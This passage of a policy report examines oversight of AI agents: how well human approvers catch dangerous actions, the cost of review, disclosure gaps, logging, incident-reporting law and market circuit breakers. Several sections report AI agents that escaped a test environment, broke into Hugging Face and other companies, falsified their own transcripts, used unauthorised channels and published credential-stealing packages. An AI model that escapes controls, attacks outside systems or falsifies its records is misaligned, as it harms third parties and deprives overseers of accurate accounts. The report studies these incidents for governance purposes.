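California thus requires the reviewer to have a reason to agree, not just to sign off. Enforcement is weaker than the bill's supporters first proposed. Legislators removed provisions that would have let workers sue for damages and required a notice whenever a system had merely assisted a decision. Newsom had already vetoed a broader bill in October 2025 that would also have made employers tell workers about such systems in advance, HR Dive reported. The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed even the narrower law, citing compliance costs and potential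 penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

### Whether people catch dangerous actions

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

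A better test of human approval is whether people reject dangerous requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

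Boredom is the obvious explanation for the decline, though the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were probably less careful than an engineer working on a live system, because none of their own code was at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish these results, since it was replacing human approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if the testers had blocked three times as many of the dangerous commands, they would still have approved most of them.

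Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Over the same range, users also interrupted more often, from about 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

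This is plausible and in some ways encouraging, but an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught something dangerous. When Anthropic sorted interruptions by reason, the most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it, so part of the rise in automatic approval may be due to which users stay.

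People also seem to supervise agents less on complex tasks, where supervision might matter most. In Anthropic's data from its wider business customers, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. All of this evidence comes from one company and mostly from software work, so a bank's loan officers might behave differently, though they would also find it harder to approve every step of a longer task.

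### What careful review costs

A hypothetical bank runs 40 agents, and each takes 30 consequential actions an hour, such as accepting a loan application or changing a credit limit. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each of these 1,200 decisions, the bank needs 40 reviewers to check them all. A rival with the same agents reviews a random 5% of its decisions, or 60 an hour, and needs two reviewers. At €40 an hour for each reviewer, the bank pays €1,600 an hour and the rival pays €80.

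Full review can still save the bank money. If staff used to spend ten minutes on each decision, the same work once needed 200 people, so employing 40 reviewers saves 160 salaries, before subtracting the cost of the agents. The 40 reviewers look extravagant only in comparison with the rival.

If a law required a person to approve every decision, the rival could hire 38 more reviewers, or it could have its two current reviewers click through all 1,200 decisions at six seconds each.

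| Policy | Reviewers | Time spent | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 40 | 2 minutes on every decision | €1,600 |
| 5% sample | 2 | 2 minutes on 60 decisions, none on the other 1,140 | €80 |
| Nominal sign-off | 2 | 6 seconds on every decision | €80 |

On paper, nominal sign-off looks the same as full review, because a named person approves every decision. It costs the same as reviewing the sample and is probably worse, since nobody examines anything properly. A badly enforced duty to approve everything can therefore replace proper review of a sample with nominal sign-off on every decision. The bank could also make the switch gradually by cutting reviewers. With 20 reviewers it would have a minute for each decision, and with ten it would have 30 seconds. If the law doesn't define how long a real review takes, no single cut is clearly a violation.

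The bank's own losses would discourage it from cutting review only if harmful decisions cost it enough. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is harmful, or 1.2 an hour, and a careful reviewer catches half of the harmful decisions she examines. Full review then prevents 0.6 harmful decisions an hour, and reviewing the sample prevents 0.03. Full review costs an extra €1,520 an hour, so it pays for itself only if each harmful decision would cost the bank more than about €2,700. If reviewers catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, that threshold rises to about €9,800. This calculation excludes losses to borrowers and other outsiders unless the law makes the bank pay for them.

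Sampling can help reviewers find frequent errors. If 2% of decisions are wrong, the rival's reviewers will find more than one mistake an hour and can have the agent repaired. They would find a one-in-1,000 error only about every 17 hours, and at least 95% of harmful decisions would get through in the meantime. Replacing approval with live supervision wouldn't help much with single mistakes either, because someone watching all 40 agents would see a new action every three seconds.

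Regulators could copy Anthropic's experiment to make nominal sign-off harder. An inspector would slip known bad decisions into the queue and count how many the reviewers stopped, which would measure oversight directly instead of relying on paperwork. A firm that gave its reviewers six seconds per decision would presumably do badly.

Requiring review is easier under the California law, because dismissals are rare compared with an agent's routine actions. If corroborating a dismissal takes two hours at $60 an hour (again invented figures), it costs $120. If the only penalty is $500, skipping this step saves money on average only when the chance of being penalized is below 24%. The notice raises that chance by telling the employee that a review took place, so that she can ask about it. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, which further discourages employers from skipping the review.

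### Approval only for irreversible actions

This suggests cutting the cost by requiring approval only for rare actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied to the 1,200 decisions above, fewer than ten an hour would need approval, and one reviewer could handle them in about 20 minutes. The bank's share would surely be higher, because nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software work and all of the bank's 1,200 decisions are consequential. But even at 10%, four reviewers would be enough.

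Fewer requests may not make people attentive. Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. What the reviewer sees probably matters as well. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but the gap suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with one technical step. A lender would likely get a better decision from a customer by showing her the rate, the term and the early repayment fee than by asking whether her agent may submit a form.

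Someone also has to decide which actions are irreversible. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose that the development team sort an agent's actions in advance into those it may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. In their example, a hospital agent may read a patient's chart, may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, and may never sign the discharge order. The scheme is sensible, but they have not yet tested it on real systems.

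If the firm that builds or uses the agent also decides which actions need approval, it has a reason to exempt too many. In the invented bank, every action moved out of the approval group saves someone two minutes. People can also disagree in good faith about which actions are reversible. A bank transfer is reversible if the money is still in the other account and the other bank cooperates, but otherwise it may not be. Safin and Balta judge reversibility by how much it costs in practice to undo an action, so they put payments in the group that is hardest to reverse. If a regulator wrote the list for all banks, none of them would gain an advantage by exempting more actions, but the list would become outdated as agents acquired new tools.

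Letting the agent decide when to ask for approval avoids the need for a list of actions that require it. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so it seems to recognize some of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic also cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments. An agent that misunderstands an action will often misjudge its consequences too. The Claude models that broke into real companies' systems during security tests had discounted evidence that the systems were real, so they would have had little reason to ask anyone.

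Small actions cause a different problem, because their combined effect can be irreversible even when each one is easy to undo. For example, an employer's scheduling agent might cut a worker's 30-hour week by one hour every week for ten weeks. Each cut is trivial, but by the end she has lost a third of her pay and may have left for another job. None of the cuts is a dismissal, and probably none is discipline, so the California law might never apply. Anthropic's 0.8% figure can't show such cases, because Anthropic scored each action separately and couldn't reconstruct the sequences they belonged to.

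A partial solution, as with payment caps, is to apply the threshold to the running total. The scheduling agent would need approval once it had cut anyone's hours by a total of more than 10% in a quarter. This keeps requests rare and gives the reviewer a change large enough to be worth reviewing. But whoever keeps the total can count only the decisions they can see. If the customer uses agents from three companies, each agent can stay below its own threshold while together they drain her savings, and her bank may be the only party able to notice.

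## Making agent behaviour visible

The other limits on agents depend on transparency. A bank can cap the total that agents move, or notice that three of them are draining the same account, only if somebody records what the agents do. Transparency can also be a limit itself, because firms may take more care when others can see the results.

People use the word for at least five different things, each with its own audience:

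| What others learn | Main audience | Decision it should improve |
|---|---|---|
| That they are dealing with an agent | The person on the other side | Whether to continue, check more carefully or ask for a human |
| Who its principal is | Websites, lenders and other firms that receive its requests | Whether to let it in, and whom to hold to a contract |
| What it did, from a log | The principal, the deployer, auditors and courts | Whether to reverse an action, narrow the agent's scope or pay compensation |
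| That something went wrong, from an incident report | Regulators, and developers whose agents may have the same fault | Whether to investigate, warn others or withdraw the agent |
| How it did in tests | Buyers, insurers and regulators | Whether to use it, and with what permissions |

A firm can disclose some things about an agent and not others. For instance, a shopping assistant may identify itself as an AI in every conversation while its developer publishes no test results. Rival developers also read test results, and they can find it harder to hold back when a competitor's capabilities are hidden.

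### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The most detailed survey of what developers disclose is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026). They started with 95 candidate products and applied three sets of criteria, as of 31 December 2025:

- **Agency.** The product had to work with little supervision, pursue broad goals, make at least three tool calls on its own, change something outside itself, and cope with vague or unfamiliar tasks.
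- **Impact.** It needed a large public following, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several groups of leading AI companies.
- **Practicality.** Members of the public had to be able to use it for general tasks without engineering skills.

Thirty products passed: 12 chat products, 13 platforms for automating business tasks, and five agents that operate a browser or a device. For each one, the researchers filled in 45 fields covering topics such as ownership, tools, emergency stops and safety testing. They used public information and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

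Eight of the fields concern safety, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%). Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. Only four agents had a system card (a published report on risks and tests) that covered the agent and not just the underlying model. For 23 agents, the researchers found no information about testing by outsiders. Developers were somewhat more willing to report on capability, and nine published benchmark results.

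The lack of reports on the agents themselves matters because an agent's behaviour depends partly on the software around its model. A bank choosing an agent for its customers would learn little from a report on how the model answers questions if it wanted to know whether the agent might transfer money incorrectly.

These figures describe disclosure, so a missing report doesn't prove that nobody ran the tests. Companies selling to businesses may show buyers their results privately. The Index is also almost a year old. But it covers prominent products, mostly from large companies, which should find it easier to publish results than a start-up would. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, had already found limited safety information in a broader set of agents, though the selection criteria changed too much between the two editions for a comparison to show a trend.

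### Identifying agents and their principals

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. If the bank customer's agent chats with a lender's employee, the employee should therefore know that it is an AI. The duty probably doesn't apply if the agent fills in the lender's web form and software processes it, because the agent isn't interacting directly with a person.

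Most developers haven't filled this gap voluntarily. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default for 21 of the 30 agents. Seven agents had stable labels and network addresses that websites could use to verify them. Six used labels like the Chrome browser's and local or residential addresses, so their visits looked like a person's.

Labels are easy to copy. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the Index with a stronger method, cryptographic signing, which works like this:

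1. The developer creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. The agent's software uses the secret key to attach a signature to each request it sends.
3. The website checks the signature with the public key, and the check fails if someone forged the signature or changed the signed parts of the request.

A valid signature shows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not who the customer is or what she has allowed the agent to do. To establish both, her bank could issue the agent a digital credential that records her consent, the permitted actions and an expiry date. The bank could then cancel the credential without changing her password. Pattison and colleagues argue that existing login standards, such as OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, could be extended to link an agent to its principal in this way.

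If an agent names the person it acts for, a shop could use that information to charge her more. Pattison and colleagues propose an exception for content that a person could view anonymously. By default, the agent would show that somebody has authorised it without revealing who.

Competition also discourages companies from identifying their agents, as Perplexity showed when it refused to identify its shopping assistant to Amazon. Suppose one shopping agent identifies itself and half the shops turn it away, while a rival passes for an ordinary browser and gets into all of them. Customers would notice only that the rival works better. Requiring every agent to identify itself would remove the rival's advantage, if someone could catch the agents that didn't comply.

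### What the bank agent's log would show

Suppose the agent has arranged the customer's car loan, and eight months later she discovers that repaying it early costs €900. A useful log would contain:

| Entry | In this case |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | The model version, the bank's instructions and the connected tools |
| Authority | Permission to compare accounts, move up to €500 and propose loans |
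| Request | The customer's own words: "Find me a cheaper car loan" |
| Information read | Twelve offers, with their terms and the time the agent read them |
| Actions | Every tool call, what the agent sent and what came back |
| Approval | The screen the customer saw, and her click nine seconds later |
| Result | The signed contract and its reference number |

Without anyone having to understand the model, the bank can use this to establish whether the agent stayed within its authority, whether the fee appeared in the offer the agent read, and whether the fee appeared on the customer's screen. If the screen left out the fee, the bank can also find every other customer who saw the same screen.

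A reader can't tell from the log why the agent chose that loan over the other eleven. The log may include a stated reason, such as the low monthly payment. That reason may be true, but the model produced it in the same way as any other text, and nobody can currently check it against the billions of operations behind the choice. The order of the offers or a phrase on the lender's website might have mattered more.

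The bank could test whether the order of the offers affects the agent's choice by rerunning the task 100 times and varying the order. If the agent picks a particular lender in 90% of the runs where that lender's offer comes first, but only 40% of those where it comes last, the order matters, whatever reason the agent gave. This would show a tendency, but it can't establish what caused the customer's own result. The test also requires the bank to have kept the original offers and to still have access to the same model.

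Agents can also tamper with their own records. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch (2026) reports in the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that about 1,200 agents were involved, and that some of them falsified their own transcripts. The bank's payment system should therefore record each transfer somewhere the agent can't edit.

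Ten of the 30 agents in the Index gave detailed records of their actions with visible reasoning, and six gave summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and firms to keep the logs for at least six months, but it has no general logging duty for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that neither the Act nor its draft technical standards use "AI agent" as a legal category. An agent that only moves savings probably falls outside the duty. Even where the duty applies, a firm might delete its logs after six months if no other law required it to keep them, and have none when the customer complained in month eight.

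### Europe's dispute over "serious incidents"

The EU AI Act has two incident-reporting duties. According to the law firm Jones Walker, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities under Article 73 within two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident. Like the Act's other duties for high-risk systems, this one doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office.

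Both duties rely on a definition that legislators wrote for AI systems before they added the rules on models. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

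On a literal reading of this list, OpenAI did not have to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody died, Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure as the EU defines it, and Herbosch sees no serious enough breach of fundamental rights on the public record. The remaining category, harm to property, seems to cover only physical objects in this context.

The Commission's guidelines add "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". This could mean only attacks on the model, but Herbosch argues that it also covers attacks by the model, because the guidelines' examples include a model copying itself out of a secure environment. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, likewise requires a report if a model's involvement led to a serious breach. Herbosch's reading fits the purpose of the duty, which is to inform the regulator of dangers it can't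 see for itself. But neither the guidelines nor the code is binding, and a company that doesn't want to report can point to the literal wording of the Act.

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI says the internal model mainly responsible for the break-in was not meant for release. But another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on public sale on 9 July, during the incident, which gives the duty to report a firmer basis. A similar attack involving only internal models might not be reportable.

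OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office but did not report one from May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson who confirmed that the company had filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

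By October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about agents that broke into outside organisations. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises coverage by Euronews. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The AI Office can at least ask about incidents that become public, so a narrow definition does the most damage when an incident stays secret and the regulator doesn't know to ask about it.

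### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report with each new model of this size, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers normally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

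The definition is narrow. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A catastrophic risk counts only once it has caused harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The remaining category, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, counts only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer judges for itself. An agent could escape a test and attack another company without meeting any of these conditions.

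The report need only include a date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description. The state may not pass it on to other developers whose models might have the same fault, and the public sees only an annual summary.

After the Hugging Face break-in, the governor issued Executive Order N-9-26, which doesn't amend the law but tells state agencies to recommend changes, including a definition that covers similar losses of control. The Institute proposes that developers report observable events, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack or circumventing its controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. It also proposes that developers report near misses and that the state have the power to demand records. Observable events seem a better test than "increased risk", because a developer can't avoid reporting an attack by taking an optimistic view of the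 risk.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but it applies only to incidents that meet the law's definition.

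### The UK Information Commissioner's enquiries

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has approached the same incidents through existing personal data law. On 8 October 2026 it announced that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent agent tests and deployments. DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ICO was concerned about agents that had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face.

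Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO opened a six-week call for evidence on how organisations manage these risks. It will use the answers in guidance and a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

These are enquiries, and the ICO has not announced that any of the four broke the law. Unlike the AI Office, it can ask what happened to people's data without first deciding whether an incident was "serious" in the EU's sense. But data protection law won't help much if an agent damages a system that holds no personal data. The law also places the duty to report a breach on the organisation responsible for the data. After a break-in, that organisation is usually the victim and may know less than the agent's developer.

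The ICO has used persuasion to improve disclosure before. After two years of its scrutiny, ten AI developers made or promised changes, including clearer information about how they use personal data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO is still checking whether they keep those promises.

### When disclosure changes little

Information is useful only to someone who can act on it. Telling the bank customer that she is talking to an agent doesn't help her if the bank has no human she can switch to. The bank would also struggle to use its own records, since the hypothetical bank in the previous section needed 40 people to check every consequential action. Her bank would need software to search the records for unusual patterns and people to examine what the software finds.

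In theory, market pressure could lead developers to disclose safety results without a law. The developer with the best results publishes them, and buyers assume that the silent developers did worse. The next best then publishes too, and so on, until only the worst has a reason to stay silent. The Index suggests that this hasn't happened with agents. One likely explanation is that buyers have no common test for comparing safety results, so developers lose little by withholding them. If so, a regulator could achieve more by specifying a test than by asking generally for openness.

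People may know what an agent did and still not know what to contest. If a lender rejects a customer because its records show the wrong income, she can correct the figure. But if all anyone can tell her is that the model ranked her application low, she doesn't know what to correct. Her best remedy may be to have a person decide the application again, which doesn't require recovering the model's reasons.

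Disclosure by one firm may be incomplete because several firms produce an agent's behaviour together. HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build their own agents, runs on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform can't foresee every use and the business can't inspect the model. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of "many hands" and argue that duties that rely on disclosure by the provider don't adequately address it.

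In the car loan case, the developer may hold the model's outputs, the bank its instructions and the customer's approval, and the lender the application. Each firm could truthfully report that its own part worked. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator would need a reference number that appears in all three records and the power to demand those records. Reconstruction becomes harder still when agents from different firms deal with each other. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticise Europe's reporting rules on this ground in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*.

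### What disclosure costs

A good log of the bank agent's actions is also a detailed history of the customer's finances, so a thief would want it. The bank can reduce the danger by storing account numbers separately and deleting what it no longer needs, but any deletion might remove something an investigator would have used.

Developers have commercial reasons for secrecy, some of them legitimate. An agent's instructions and the software around its model may have taken years to refine, and a rival could copy them from a full public log. Security is a stronger reason for secrecy. If a developer publishes the exact text that tricked its agent into sending money, criminals can use it against similar agents until someone fixes the fault. But other developers need the same text quickly to protect their own products.

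The usual answer to both problems is to give different audiences different amounts of detail. The public might learn that an agent made unauthorised transfers, while the regulator and the affected developers are told how it did so. This protects secrets better than full publication, but outsiders have to trust the regulator to act on what it knows.

Much of the cost is also fixed. If logging, testing and reporting cost €300,000 a year, a bank with a million agent users pays €0.30 per user, while a start-up with 3,000 users pays €100 per user. Exempting small firms, as SB 53's revenue threshold does for some duties, protects competition. But a small firm's agent can still move large sums, so the threshold for logging rules might be better based on what the agent is allowed to do.

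### Transparency from platforms

The duties described so far all fall on the agent's side. Pattison and colleagues propose principles under which platforms would also have to publish what access they allow agents, what they block and why. If two lenders secretly block the bank customer's agent, she might conclude that it is bad at comparing loans. If she knew about the blocks, she could switch to another agent or look at those lenders' offers herself.

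The proposal would also make identification fairer. If agents have to identify themselves while platforms can secretly discriminate against them, identification makes it easier for platforms to choose which agents to block. Published policies would let customers, rival platforms and regulators see whether a platform that cites security as its reason blocks every agent or only those that compete with its own.

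Pattison and colleagues think the Federal Trade Commission could help in the United States, because it can act against companies that mislead consumers. A service that sells subscriptions without disclosing that it blocks subscribers' agents might be leaving out a fact that would affect their decision to buy. This argument gets stronger as more people rely on agents, but it remains untested, and recent court defeats have made it risky for the Commission to write broad new rules. Pattison and colleagues consider legislation a better way to set common standards for identification and disclosure. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft on access for agents, the AI AGENT Act, on 29 June 2026.

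Platforms could fairly object that explaining in detail how they detect bots would help malicious ones evade detection. A website can avoid most of this risk by publishing its policy without its detection methods. For example, it could state that it allows identified agents to make up to 60 requests a minute and blocks any agent that tries to log in with a stolen password. When it turns an agent away, it could give the reason and a way to appeal, so that the customer at least learns that her agent wasn't at fault.

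## Slowing the transactions agents make

Logs and incident reports help only if somebody reads them in time, and a fast agent can do most of its damage before anyone does. Suppose a faulty agent loses €50 on every transaction and a person notices after half an hour. The fault costs €1,500 if the agent makes one transaction a minute, but €9 million if it makes 100 a second. In a similar case on 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million.

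Speed is also dangerous because agents react to one another. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) describes this feedback with a formula. Suppose a share price falls by 1% for some outside reason, and agents respond by selling enough to push it down by another κ%. They respond to that fall in the same way, and so on, so the total percentage fall is 1 + κ + κ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − κ) as long as κ is below 1. If κ is 0.5, the total fall is 2%, and if κ is 0.8, it is 5%. This can happen even if none of the agents is faulty. Bargain hunters normally absorb some of the selling, but faster agents leave them less time to do so between rounds.

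Stock exchanges have dealt with fast automated traders for decades, so they provide most of the evidence on how to slow transactions down.

### Delays, rate limits and loss limits

A mandatory delay makes a transaction wait before it takes effect, and the right length depends on who is supposed to use the delay. A bank could hold its agents' transfers for an hour, so that a customer who gets an alert can still cancel. IEX, an American stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. That is too short for a person to act, but it gives the exchange's computers time to update certain prices before a faster trader can exploit them.

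A rate limit, which caps the number of transactions in a given period, spreads out a rush of withdrawals, whereas a fixed delay only postpones it. If 100,000 agents each try to withdraw €500 at noon and the bank holds every transfer for an hour, €50 million leaves at one o'clock. If the bank instead lets through 1,000 transfers a minute, the money takes 100 minutes to leave, and staff can look for the cause while most of the money is still there. The bank needs to know who runs each agent, though, because a firm can get around a per-agent limit by running ten agents.

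Position limits cap how much of an asset an agent may hold, and loss limits stop it from trading once it has lost a set amount. Unlike a spending cap, a loss limit depends on how the agent's trades turn out. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) points out that conventional automated trading already has similar safeguards. American brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and European firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders. Knight Capital was already subject to the American rule in 2012, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls.

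Wang and Saxena also examined 15 academic designs for trading agents built on language models, seven of which had published code. None of the seven enforced a position or loss limit outside the model. These are research prototypes that can't place real orders, so this doesn't show that investors are unprotected. But companies copy published designs, and a broker's limits only partly replace the missing ones because they apply to each customer separately.

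### The race for microseconds

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that this rule itself makes traders compete on speed.

Suppose Ana has offered to sell 1,000 shares in an index fund at €100.01. The price of a futures contract on the same index jumps, and the shares are now worth €100.10. Ana and Ben see the jump at the same moment and have the same information. Ana sends a message to cancel her offer, and Ben sends an order to accept it. If Ben's message arrives 10 millionths of a second earlier, he gains 9 cents a share, or €90, and Ana loses the same amount.

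Ana could buy faster equipment, but then Ben would have a reason to do the same. She could also charge slightly more for her shares to cover such losses, in which case ordinary investors would pay for the race.

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects orders for a short period, for example a tenth of a second, and executes them together at a single price. Ben's lead matters only if the price jumps so late in the period that his order makes it into the batch and Ana's cancellation doesn't. If jumps come at random times, the chance of this is 1 in 10,000. Even then, other traders in the same batch would bid against Ben and push the price towards €100.10.

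Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured what this arms race costs. They used 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days on the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary market data leave out (NBER, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*). They found about one race a minute in each of the largest British stocks, most commonly lasting five to ten millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for over 80% of the wins and losses.

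The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price step. But these sums add up to roughly $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets, equivalent to a tax of about 50 cents on a €10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the race would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. The worldwide figure is an extrapolation from one exchange in autumn 2015, and Budish helped produce both the estimate and the proposed remedy. Still, the evidence is unusually direct, because the failed messages show who lost each race.

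Language models are too slow for the fastest trading. Even small ones take hundreds of milliseconds to respond, according to *Agentic Trading* (2026), so the fastest traders have to use fixed rules or much smaller programs. Processing trades in batches every tenth of a second would hardly affect an agent that takes minutes to decide.

The same idea applies more widely, because any first-come rule rewards speed. If a website sells concert tickets to whoever asks first, people will want the fastest shopping agent. Collecting requests for an hour and then drawing lots would remove that advantage. Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, argue that agents which learn from experience may discover whatever behaviour a market's rules reward, including racing or strategic delay. If so, it makes sense to change what the rules reward as well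 as the agents themselves. They offer no data, and they note that batching makes price changes less continuous. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues predicted that batching would make brief crashes less likely.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically halts or slows trading when a measured quantity, usually a price fall, crosses a threshold. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. During the fall, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important stock-index futures contract for five seconds. A committee could not have met quickly enough to order it. Selling pressure eased during the pause, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

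American exchanges also halt all stock trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and they did so four times in March 2020.

China's attempt at a market-wide circuit breaker went badly. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index crossed both thresholds on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5% in less than 15 minutes, and the fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker from the next day.

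Investors who expect a trading halt have a reason to sell before it begins, and this reason grows as the threshold gets closer. In 1994 the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam used a theoretical model to show that this early selling can increase price swings and make a halt more likely. China's thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt investors knew that a small further fall would prevent them from selling until the next day. The speed of the second fall fits the theory, but investors were also worried about China's economy and currency that week, so it's hard to say how much of the selling the circuit breaker caused.

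### Simulated markets with language-model agents

Real markets have so far provided little evidence on language-model agents. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in the June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Private investors may be adopting it faster, since the broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September. Because evidence from real markets is limited, researchers have turned to simulations.

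Wang and Saxena asked three language models what they would do with 300 shares in 108 market situations, which combined different price changes with either no news or an unconfirmed report of an investigation into the company's accounts. They then simulated an hour of trading in one stock with a constant true value of $100. Up to 800 agents traded in line with the models' answers, while other traders bought below $100 and sold above it. Each agent made a decision every 240 seconds, about as long as TradingAgents, a popular academic design, took in their tests.

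In one scenario, an outside seller sold 220,000 shares within five minutes. Adding 400 agents that followed the answers of one model, DeepSeek, made the fall much deeper, especially when the agents decided more often:

| Setting | Average deepest fall |
|---|---|
| No agents | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, deciding every 240 seconds | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, deciding every 120 seconds | 24.6% |
| 400 agents, deciding every 60 seconds | 35.9% |
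| 400 agents, deciding every 60 seconds, with two controls | 9.2% |

The faster agents sold sooner during the fall, before other traders had absorbed the earlier sales. The first control froze new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within 60 seconds. The second capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full position. Together, the controls eliminated the agents' contribution to the crash but did not reduce the original 9.2% fall.

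The results depended heavily on the choice of model. Agents that followed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna didn't sell just because prices were falling, so they left the outside crash unchanged. The simulated stock was also thinly traded, and causing a crash in deeper markets took correspondingly more agents.

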